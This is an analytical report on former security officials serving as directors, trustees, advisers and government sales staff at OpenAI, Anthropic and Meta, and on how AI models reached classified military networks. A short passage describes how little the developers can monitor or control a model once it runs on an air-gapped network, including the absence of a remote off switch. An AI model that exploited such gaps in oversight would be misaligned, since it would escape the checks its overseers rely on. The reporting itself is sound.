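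Still, "only one reason" is wrong, because OpenAI had an obvious use for someone who understood state hackers. It had already suffered a break-in, and foreign governments would like to steal its model weights. The government also doesn't need a friendly director to get users' data, because it can compel American companies to hand it over.

There is no documented decision by OpenAI's board to give the NSA access to users' conversations. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that OpenAI is not cooperating, because surveillance orders often come with a ban on disclosing them, and secret cooperation would look much the same from outside as none. Snowden has not shown that Nakasone's appointment had anything to do with surveillance, but OpenAI could not easily prove that it did not.

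The Quincy Institute objected to the revolving door in *Responsible Statecraft*, arguing that a general who has just left the Pentagon can help a supplier win business there and that his move draws the technology industry closer to the military. This is the more plausible worry, given OpenAI's later deal to serve the Pentagon's classified network. But OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined the board, so his vote cannot explain that change. As a retired four-star general, he was also subject to the two-year lobbying ban. The ban still allowed him to advise OpenAI's executives, and no law would have required anyone to disclose it if he did.

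Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. As of September 2026, the answer was not public. Nakasone may have pushed for the contract, tried to tighten it, or had no say in it.

The evidence for the cybersecurity case is a little better. After its 90-day review, the committee backed more staff for round-the-clock security and tighter limits on what information employees could see. OpenAI also began considering an industry group for AI companies to share information about threats. That idea may reflect Nakasone's influence, since the NSA under him had set up a center to exchange such information with private companies. But any competent security adviser might have suggested these measures, and the recommendations came from the whole committee.

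### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees hold special Class T shares, which carry the right to elect directors but only a tiny claim on the company's profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees are not allowed to have a personal stake in Anthropic. The original plan let them choose one of five directors at first and a majority within about four years. Their appointees became a majority in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

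The trustees can therefore replace Anthropic's chief executive, but only by electing directors willing to do so. They cannot sign or veto a Pentagon contract and, unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot halt releases. Under the safety policy Anthropic followed in 2025, the chief executive and another designated executive judged whether a model was safe enough to release, then shared their reasoning with the board and the trustees. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, although the required share grows over time. Lawyers who helped design the Trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in their 2023 account.

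Richard Fontaine became a trustee in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and previously worked at the NSC, at the State Department and in Congress. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic linked his appointment to AI's growing effect on national security.

*Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* (Wiggers, 2025) notes that Fontaine's appointment came a day after the company announced models built for national security customers. Anthropic must have been developing those models before he arrived, which suggests that it recruited him for a direction it had already chosen.

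In fact the Trust had included a former security official from the beginning. Jason Matheny, one of the original trustees in 2023, had coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before becoming head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. He stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Fontaine's think tank also publishes on AI policy, including the export controls that Anthropic has lobbied for, and it is hard to see why the same concern would not apply to him. (Christiano, now at OpenAI, was another of the original trustees.)

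The most recent trustee from the foreign policy world is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was appointed in January 2026 (Sharma, *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His White House experience was in domestic policy, so he does not count as a former security official here.

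The Trust's main power is choosing directors, so its choices are better evidence of what the trustees have wanted. Besides Narasimhan, they picked Jay Kreps, who runs a data software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. None of the three came from the military or intelligence. The Trust does not publish its deliberations, so Fontaine's influence on Narasimhan's selection or any other decision is unknown.

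### Dina Powell McCormick at Meta

Dina Powell McCormick was a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump White House from 2017 to early 2018, and earlier an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush. She spent much longer in finance, including 16 years at Goldman Sachs. She joined Meta's board in April 2025, left that December, and became the company's president and vice chairman in January 2026.

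Meta's directors have less power than OpenAI's. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so he could probably replace the directors before they could dismiss him. Powell McCormick likely has more influence as Meta's president than she had as a voting director. She helps guide the company's strategy and works with the teams building its data centers, and Zuckerberg said she would focus on getting governments and sovereign investors to help build and pay for them.

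That is mostly a banker's job, though knowing ministers and presidents helps. Trump publicly congratulated Meta on hiring her, and her husband, Dave McCormick, is a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Her year at the NSC is probably less useful to Meta than those connections. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies in November 2024, five months before she joined the board.

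## Advisory councils and senior counselors

Advisers have none of a director's legal powers. They cannot vote on a contract, dismiss a chief executive or demand to see the company's records, and executives can stop consulting them at any time. They can influence a decision only if executives tell them about it early enough for advice to matter, and then follow that advice.

Advisers also have fewer obligations than directors. Directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, so a director who stands to gain from a deal has to disclose that and usually stays out of the vote. An adviser owes the company whatever their contract requires, which may be little more than confidentiality. Many advisers have other employers. Federal antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors, but the ban does not explicitly cover advisers.

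Outsiders have a hard time tracing what advisers to private companies do, because the companies' councils don't have to announce meetings or open their records to the public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally imposes both requirements on government panels such as the Defense Innovation Board, which Eric Schmidt chaired.

### Who sits on Anthropic's council

Anthropic announced its eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on August 27, 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced anything similar at the time, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. The table groups most of the members by their former work. The last column gives a senator's party, or the party of the administration in which an official held a political post.

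| Member | Former post | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator from Missouri, on the Intelligence Committee | Republican |
| Jon Tester | Senator from Montana | Democratic |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | Republican |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Democratic |
| Dave Luber | Head of cybersecurity at the NSA; executive director of Cyber Command | Career official |
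| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Republican |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency; earlier ran Sandia National Laboratories | Democratic |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Democratic |
| Josh Hodges | NSC staff; later adviser to the House speaker | Republican |
| Richard Fontaine | NSC staff; also a trustee who helps choose Anthropic's directors | Republican |

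The council has nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and its two former heads of the nuclear agency served under different presidents. Anthropic presumably wanted members whom officials of either party would take seriously. But none of the listed members had held a political post in Trump's second administration, which was in office when the council began. The Republicans had served under George W. Bush, in Trump's first term or in Congress.

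Tester and Blunt don't count as former security officials, but they may be among the most useful members for dealing with Congress. Tester chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget.

Several members had other jobs. Shanahan was running Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for Boeing and parts for military aircraft. Blunt had joined the lobbying firm Husch Blackwell Strategies after leaving the Senate. Fontaine's think tank takes money from defense contractors and technology companies. ExecutiveBiz, a news site for government contractors, reported that Cohen was teaching at Yale Law School and Tester was a fellow at the University of Chicago.

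These jobs are common for retired officials, but they can make it unclear who someone is speaking for. If Blunt calls a senator about AI policy, the senator might reasonably ask whether Anthropic or one of the lobbying firm's clients prompted the call. It is also unclear whether Anthropic pays the members in cash, in shares or at all.

### What Anthropic asked the council to do

Anthropic asked the council to look for valuable government uses of AI, particularly in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, according to CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives. BABL AI's *Anthropic Launches National Security Advisory Council to Guide AI Use* reports that the council would also help the company deepen its partnerships with government agencies and would promote standards for responsible use.

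Finding uses and deepening partnerships both resemble sales work. A former head of NSA cybersecurity can tell engineers which of an analyst's tasks take the longest and which mistakes would be unacceptable. This advice draws on real expertise, and it also helps Anthropic build a product the NSA would buy.

Helping to write standards is different because standards can limit what a supplier does, though they can also favor a supplier. If agencies adopted a standard that required extensive safety testing, Anthropic could meet it more easily than a company that had done little testing. The standard would help Anthropic win business even if the council believed it was good for the country.

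The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons and oversees the laboratories that design them, is the best example of how the three jobs fit together. In April 2024, while Hruby ran it, the agency began testing whether Anthropic's model, Claude, would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic cannot easily test for this alone because much of the information it would need to look for is classified. Anthropic and the agency then built a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic described it publicly the same month it announced the council.

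That work clearly had a safety purpose, and Hruby could probably advise Anthropic well on continuing it. But the agency also oversees Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was already using Claude by then. Anthropic had therefore recruited two former heads of an agency that was both a partner in its safety testing and, through its laboratories, a customer.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council as a commercial move to secure Anthropic's place in a sector with a lot of money and high demand for computing power. Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, had built a version of Claude for classified work that "refuses less," and was offering its models to federal agencies for $1.

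The commercial motive is plausible, though those facts also show that Anthropic had entered the market without the council. Tom's Hardware is less convincing when it argues that Anthropic recruited people from the Energy Department, which includes the nuclear agency, to secure scarce computing hardware. Hruby and Gordon-Hagerty had overseen nuclear weapons, and Anthropic got most of its chips through Amazon and Google.

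Anthropic said it would name more members as its government partnerships expanded. It is unclear whether it has done so, how often the council meets, or whether the council has given written advice. The council's three jobs came with no deadlines or promised publications, so it could be active without publishing anything.

### James Baker, strategist-in-residence at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic hired James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025. The office, founded in 1973 and often called the Pentagon's think tank, compares the United States with its rivals over decades. In a net assessment of China, for example, analysts might study its population and industry as well as its missiles to judge which side the trends favor. The office wrote for the secretary of defense and a few other senior officials and had no authority to buy weapons.

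Under its founder, Andrew Marshall, the office predicted that computers would make warfare much faster and precise weapons far more common. A 2016 study under Baker predicted a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI that would make fighting cheaper and reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets. Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* cites Ukraine's use of drones against costly Russian ships and air defenses as an example of that trend. Baker had therefore been thinking about AI for about a decade before Anthropic hired him.

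His job is to lead analysis of how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China. He told Washington Technology that people were not spending enough time on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than their creators expect. He thought the greatest risk was that present institutions might not survive in the long term, "in war and in peace," and said he had come to Anthropic partly to work on this question.

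The timing was odd if Anthropic wanted Baker to help it sell to the government, which was then removing the company's products from federal agencies because it had refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Pentagon's leaders had also shown that they could do without Baker's former office. They closed it in March 2025, saying the department wanted to concentrate on pressing national security challenges, and brought back a smaller version that October.

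Washington Technology quotes no one who objected to the appointment. Senator Chuck Grassley had complained that Baker's Pentagon office was spending money on poorly documented research contracts and had not produced a true net assessment in years. Those complaints are about how Baker ran a government office and have little to do with whether he should advise an AI company.

A more relevant question is whether Baker's other jobs conflict with his work at Anthropic. He is also a senior fellow for strategic competition at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization, and a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. If, as a fellow, he recommended the export controls that Anthropic lobbies for, he would be supporting his other employer's position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* lists his job at Anthropic, so readers can learn of it if they look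 him up.

### Dan Driscoll, senior counselor at OpenAI

Driscoll's job at OpenAI involves working more closely with its customers. He will work with governments, companies and universities on what OpenAI calls "practical modernization initiatives," mainly among US allies, and will explain to the company's own teams what security agencies need. OpenAI said his hiring builds on Daybreak, its program to help allies and partners defend their computer networks. Constantin reports that OpenAI had already opened Daybreak to Ukraine and pitched it to American utilities.

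Driscoll will therefore advise both the company and the defense ministries it would like as customers. A ministry that asks him how to modernize might expect guidance as impartial as an American official's, even though he works for a potential seller.

Driscoll had resigned as Army secretary in September, after 18 months. Defense One's *‘Change agent’ Army secretary resigns* (2026) cites a source who said a primary cause was Hegseth's removal of generals tied to Driscoll's efforts to transform the Army. Driscoll had promoted cheap battlefield drones, cut procurement rules for the companies that make them, and tried to replace custom-built military software with commercial products.

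Gwanhoo Lee, the American University professor, told Rogelberg that Driscoll's new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. The switch to commercial software, for example, probably helps companies like OpenAI, which Driscoll joined soon after promoting the switch. That does not make the policy corrupt, since officials and technology companies had wanted the change for years. There is also no public evidence that Driscoll favored OpenAI or discussed a job with it while making decisions that affected it. Federal ethics law would have required him to stay out of such decisions once he began negotiating for a job.

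In June 2025, during his tenure as Army secretary and more than a year before OpenAI hired him, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit to advise it on modernization. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research.

Driscoll also has information that OpenAI's competitors would like to have, such as which programs the Army intended to cut and what it expected to need next. He cannot legally disclose classified information or confidential bids, but he is likely to draw on his knowledge of the Army's priorities when OpenAI's staff ask him what to build. The lobbying ban, which probably applies to him until September 2028, does little to prevent this because he can still advise the company on its products.

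Another restriction affects his work with allies. For a year after leaving office, senior officials may not help a foreign government influence a decision by a US agency. Suppose Ukraine wanted the Pentagon to pay for OpenAI's security tools. Driscoll could show Ukrainian officials how the tools work, but he probably could not help them write the request. The example is plausible because, as Army secretary, he dealt directly with Ukrainian officials and made several trips to Europe to broker talks on ending the war.

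### Why the companies might want them

The companies might want these former officials for their advice, introductions or reputations. Advice best explains Baker's appointment. Anthropic gave him a subject to study, his old office had lost much of its standing, and the company had little prospect of selling to the Pentagon that month. The case for this explanation will be much stronger if he publishes assessments that Anthropic's executives dislike, or if the company changes a plan because of his work. If he mostly gives speeches, Anthropic may have wanted a distinguished strategist to make its warnings about AI sound more credible.

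Watchdog groups tend to favor the second explanation. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls the revolving door a tool for getting both lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari works for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government. The group also publishes a list of people who have moved, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), first released in August. The list is useful, but it does not show what anyone did in their new jobs. Former Biden officials are also a strange choice for a company that wants contracts from Trump's appointees, unless it is thinking about Congress or the next administration.

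Records of meetings would be better evidence. Lobbying reports name registered lobbyists and the agencies they contacted, and journalists can request officials' calendars under the Freedom of Information Act, but neither source would reliably show the role of an adviser who makes a phone call and then lets a salesperson attend the meeting. Contract data could also help. If introductions mattered, Anthropic's business should have grown faster at the nuclear laboratories, which had two former bosses on the council, than at similar agencies that had none. Livermore's earlier use of Claude would not count, and the 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products leaves only about half a year of data.

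That order is still the hardest test the council has faced. Anthropic could call on a former acting defense secretary, a former CIA deputy director and two former senators, but their contacts, if they used them, did not stop the government from designating it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Yet in April Anthropic included a few federal agencies among the first users of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Agencies' strong demand for the model may have done more for Anthropic's access to government than the council did.

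If Anthropic wanted the council to help its reputation, that would explain why it announced a bipartisan list of prominent people, many with little technical background in AI. It could have hired them quietly if it wanted only their advice. Outsiders could test this explanation by looking for the members' names in bids and sales presentations, some of which become public when a losing bidder sues, and by asking buyers whether the names influenced their decisions. Tom's Hardware warned that close ties to the Pentagon could put off some of Claude's users.

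OpenAI seems most likely to have recruited Driscoll for introductions, mostly to foreign governments. He can add little to the company's AI expertise, but he has recently met many of the ministers and generals who decide what allied armies buy. The strongest evidence for this explanation would be if Daybreak spread first to the countries he dealt with as Army secretary, and if he attended the meetings where those governments agreed to use it.

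## Former officials who run government policy and sales

The work of former officials in policy and sales jobs is easier to trace than that of advisers, because contracts, job advertisements and court filings record some of it. Their main task is to get the company's model onto a government network on terms that both sides accept. The company needs usage terms that fit the agency's work, people with clearances, an approved place to run the model, a contract, and engineers to make it work. Former officials help much more with some of these than with others.

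### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It first made exceptions to its usage policy, which it had written into contracts with selected agencies by June 2024, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis," such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

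A lawyer can draft an exception like that, and an engineer can test whether the model is reliable enough for the task, but a former official can tell them what the words will mean in practice. The phrase "legally authorized" covers whatever the agencies' lawyers believe the law allows, and someone who has worked with those lawyers knows how broadly they can interpret the law.

In October 2025 Anthropic was planning to expand how agencies could use Claude, a person familiar with the plans told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025). Agencies would be able to use it to conduct cyber operations with a human involved, to make recommendations about intelligence as well as analyze it, and to write war games and training materials. They could also test future uses in a closed environment. The source attributed the change to more capable and reliable models. It is not known whether former officials at the company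 pushed for it.

A developer's terms matter less when another company sells its models. In 2023 OpenAI still prohibited military use, but the Pentagon could access its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which did not follow the same policy, according to OpenAI employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

The company also needs staff with clearances, which is difficult for the frontier companies because clearances generally go only to US citizens. According to ClearanceJobs, Katrina Mulligan, who runs national security partnerships at OpenAI, told a conference that roughly half its research team "aren't U.S. persons," meaning that they are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A former official may have a clearance that is easy to restore, and knows how to get other people sponsored, but usually cannot fix a model that stops working. Anthropic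 could put off much of this problem in 2024 because its partners already employed cleared engineers.

Those partners were Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic and Palantir announced the arrangement in November 2024. Claude ran on SageMaker, an Amazon service for operating models, inside an environment that Palantir hosted with Amazon's support. Agencies used Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, which connects a model to a customer's own data. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers information classified up to secret.

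Former officials can do little to speed up an accreditation. They may know which one a buyer requires, but engineers have to build the security controls and document them for government assessors. Anthropic avoided that work by using its partners' system.

The agencies also had to keep the model from giving secrets to the wrong people. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq. If an agency trained a model on all its files, the model might give her the real names of American agents in Asia. The usual solution is to keep the files outside the model. When she asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only a library of documents for her assignment. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. Many systems then delete the exchange, and the model never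 trains on it.

Intelligence veterans also work on the supporting software, often at little-known companies. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, runs Unstructured, which turns agencies' disorderly files into text that AI systems can search. Nicolas Chaillan founded Ask Sage, a platform used by thousands of Pentagon teams. He told German that the market for this supporting software was probably worth $2 billion.

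### What the Pentagon contracts require

Palantir gave Anthropic an existing route to government agencies. In July 2025, Anthropic also signed a contract directly with the Pentagon to build prototypes, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, which show that the deals involved far more than software.

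The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models and likely future applications, and comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and tell the Pentagon how adversaries were using the technology, sometimes in classified briefings.

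These terms make a former official's private contacts less valuable. If employees with security clearances can attend an official briefing on the Pentagon's plans for AI, the company has less need to learn about those plans through a retired general's contacts, though it still needs someone who can tell which plans are funded.

The companies also agreed to help the Pentagon anticipate the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies had offered little evidence for their forecasts and tended to stress risks that served their own interests, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon should still ask the labs, because they know things about their unreleased models that no outsider does. But Khlaaf's objection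 is stronger when a former Pentagon official presents the forecast, because the audience may take it for a colleague's judgment.

After a company signs a contract, its engineers have to make the model useful to people who did not ask for it. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world. A former officer can explain to the engineers how a headquarters runs, but after a few months the engineers probably know more about how its staff use the model than anyone in OpenAI's Washington office.

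Former officials in these jobs may also be the company's best chance of noticing misuse. AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* describes a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, who said that Anthropic loses all access to Claude once a contractor runs it on a network cut off from the internet. He said there was no remote off switch or backdoor. The company was answering a claim that it could sabotage military operations, so it had good reason to emphasize how little control it had. Without access, it could also do little to enforce its usage policy.

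OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would supply its models only through the cloud and run its own safety software, including classifiers it could update. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would also be involved. If that works as described, OpenAI can check what happens on the network much better than Anthropic could. But the engineers' main job is to help the customer, and the Pentagon redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in the papers that The Intercept obtained.

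### Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan in February 2024. She had worked for the National Security Council, the Justice Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and managed the White House's response to the Snowden disclosures, according to her biography for the National Security Institute's *AI on the Battlefield*. At the Pentagon, she was the second-ranking official for special operations policy, then chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*.

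Katrina Mulligan's job at OpenAI includes both setting limits on the company's government work and arranging that work. In UCLA Law's interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she said that on any given day she might be designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Pentagon or negotiating terms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in June 2025 she was running four projects, for the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry.

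There is a good argument for giving policy and sales to the same person. Someone who knows what special operations forces do can write a restriction that fits their work, while a lawyer without that knowledge might write one that is meaningless or impossible to follow. The danger is that a negotiator who wants the deal will prefer limits the customer already accepts.

A contract document released to The Intercept called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates," meaning it would seldom decline a military request. OpenAI told Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that the document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, its negotiators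 secured a change that mattered more than most of what the company has published about its principles, though it is not public which of them secured it.

Mulligan told UCLA Law that she had become convinced that the decade's most important national security decisions would be made at AI companies, not in government. That is a sensible reason to change employers, but it is in some tension with OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), in which the company said that the democratic process should settle many of the most consequential questions and that companies should help inform those decisions, "not make them alone."

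OpenAI published a set of national security principles with that statement in July 2026. It had asked David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, to help run the drafting and give his independent judgment. Employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships also took part. Former officials were therefore involved both as employees and as an outside adviser, but they did not write the principles by themselves.

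Sasha Baker joined in August 2024 as head of national security policy. In 2023 she was acting under secretary of defense for policy, running the office that writes the National Defense Strategy. Before that she worked at the NSC, for Senator Elizabeth Warren, and as deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ash Carter, who had an office set up in Mountain View to bring the Pentagon closer to technology companies.

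Baker mostly explains OpenAI to the government. She has been taking the company's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to give policymakers the technical facts, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*. At a conference in the spring of 2026, she said AI could change everything from paperwork to the "targeting cycle," the process a military uses to choose and strike targets. She also said that no language model was foolproof and that the government would have to teach a generation of analysts and soldiers to keep using their own judgment.

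Policymakers need to hear from engineers, and few engineers could arrange such a meeting as easily as Baker can. But a company that chooses which engineers visit Congress also has some control over which problems Congress hears about.

The policy operation extends beyond the Pentagon business. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *National Security Lead, State and Local Government* describes a post under the company's head of global national security policy. The person in this post deals with state and big-city officials responsible for policing, emergencies and election security. OpenAI could use these relationships to sell software, shape state laws or learn about threats, and the advertisement is consistent with more than one of these purposes.

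Mulligan and Baker also present the government's point of view inside OpenAI. Both addressed the February 27, 2026 staff meeting at which Altman described the coming Pentagon deal (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Employees with doubts about the deal heard the case for it partly from these two former senior Pentagon officials, who could answer questions about how the department works that nobody else in the room could. But they were hardly neutral about their old employer or a deal that their own teams would carry out.

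### Joseph Larson and Connie LaRossa at OpenAI

Joseph Larson, whom OpenAI hired as head of government in July 2025, has moved back and forth between the military and its suppliers. He worked at Palantir, served as deputy chief of the Pentagon's Project Maven, and then joined a private equity firm and the weapons maker Anduril. He returned to the Pentagon to run Maven from 2021 to 2022. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, responsible for what the office called algorithmic warfare. In that role he oversaw the creation of Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group on generative AI. He then returned to Anduril as chief of staff, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*.

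He therefore knows the office that bought the 2025 prototypes and how to sell to it. At OpenAI he is responsible for dealings with federal, state, local and foreign governments. The company had grouped this work as OpenAI for Government in June 2025, including existing customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories.

Larson appears to be the person the Pentagon called in early 2026 when its talks with Anthropic were failing. This is one of the clearest reported cases in which a former official's standing played a part in a deal, but buyers normally call the head of government sales, and the Pentagon might have called whoever held the job.

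His views on how the government should buy AI also suit his employer. In remarks reported by GovCon Wire, he said that government purchasing still resembles the way the country bought military equipment before the Second World War, and that agencies need to keep exchanging feedback with the people who develop the models. Engineers who have watched a model fail in an unfamiliar setting would probably agree, but this need for feedback is also a reason for the government to keep working closely with OpenAI's staff for years.

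Larson left the Pentagon in 2024, so any lobbying ban under Section 1045 would have expired in 2025 or 2026, depending on the grade of his post. He is a colonel and intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve. In July 2026 he also joined the board of Arkenstone Defense, which helps technology firms become government suppliers, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. Some of Arkenstone's customers could be OpenAI's partners, and some could compete with OpenAI for the same money. He would need to keep out of Arkenstone's dealings with them, and outsiders cannot check whether he does.

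Connie LaRossa spent more than a decade at the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, mostly handling relations with Congress. She then represented national security clients at General Dynamics' technology business and at the lobbying firm Cornerstone Government Affairs. By May 2022 she was responsible for national security policy at Google, and she now leads OpenAI's work on it, according to *Connie LaRossa*, a biography from INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials. She knows how Congress authorizes a program in one bill and funds it in another, which matters to a company selling to the Pentagon because Congress can cut the budget of an office the company has already won over.

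The former officials are only part of OpenAI's government operation. OpenAI's job listing for *Head of Government Cyber Integration* names eight groups that share the government cyber work, including research, security, legal and communications. A separate unit, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, carries out the 2025 Pentagon contract, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*.

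### The Lever's count of over a dozen hires

The best-known attempt to count OpenAI's hires is *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), which The Lever, an investigative news site, published on April 1, 2026. Burke reported that OpenAI had recruited "over a dozen government insiders" with decades of national security experience and used their connections to win Pentagon contracts. Jacobin's republished version, *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, calls the hires "former defense bureaucrats."

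Burke gives no method for the count, such as a rule for whom to include or a set of records he searched. The article mentions 14 people, four of them unnamed, who did very different jobs.

| Group | People | Former security officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy and sales | Katrina Mulligan, Sasha Baker, Joseph Larson, Connie LaRossa | Yes |
| Board | Paul Nakasone | Yes |
| Data centers and infrastructure | Morgan Dwyer, Benjamin Schwartz | Yes, from earlier in their careers |
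| Lobbyists from a Senate office | Matt Rimkunas, Meghan Dorn | No |
| Adviser from the Senate | Laphonza Butler | No |
| Unnamed | A former NSC spokesperson, a Pentagon aide on Indo-Pacific security, a Justice Department national security adviser and a Pentagon communications staffer | Probably |

Dwyer and Schwartz joined OpenAI from jobs implementing the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Both had previously worked at the Pentagon, so it is fair to call them former security officials, but OpenAI hired them to help build data centers. Rimkunas and Dorn had worked for Senator Lindsey Graham, a prominent defense hawk, and both are registered to lobby for OpenAI. Burke acknowledged that neither had much experience in the executive branch.

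That leaves 11 people who probably fit the definition of a former security official, and only four whose jobs clearly involve government policy or sales in national security. "Over a dozen" is a reasonable count of people with Washington experience, but a poor measure of how many worked on getting defense business.

Burke also makes some factual errors. He dates OpenAI's partnership with Anduril to June 2025, but Anduril announced it in December 2024, according to The Washington Times. The later date puts the partnership after Donald Trump's return to office, which supports Burke's suggestion that Altman might have used it to win favor with Trump's allies in the technology industry. Altman could have had that motive in December, a month after the election. But the partnership came before both the 2025 contract and Larson's arrival, so neither can explain it.

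The papers Biddle obtained show that the 2026 agreement expanded the 2025 prototype deal, which already had a ceiling of $200 million. The article describes the 2026 agreement as a new $200 million contract, but adding the two deals would probably count the same ceiling twice.

Burke's account of some careers also needs correcting. He says LaRossa was a legislative director at the Pentagon, but INSA's biography lists that job at Homeland Security. He also leaves out Mulligan's time as the Army secretary's chief of staff. Including it would have helped his case, since the Army is a large potential customer.

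None of this disproves Burke's main argument. OpenAI lifted its ban on military use and then hired several people who knew the Pentagon well. The four people in policy and sales are better evidence for that argument than the full list of 14.

### Anthropic's officials and salespeople

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, was the White House coordinator for technology and national security from 2021 to 2025. He ran American strategy for technology competition with China, including export controls, and negotiated with allies about it, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Earlier, he wrote speeches for a defense secretary and worked on strategic planning at the National Security Council. He is also a fellow at the Hoover Institution.

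Chhabra's experience is in making policy across many agencies, which is useful for deciding what Anthropic should ask of governments but less useful for getting software approved for a classified network. He was still at the White House when Anthropic and Palantir announced their arrangement in November 2024, so he did not set it up for the company.

Sarah Heck, who leads Anthropic's public policy work, also served on the NSC staff, where she worked on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy under President Obama. She later worked at the payments company Stripe. She counts as a former security official because she served at the NSC, although little of her work there involved weapons or spying.

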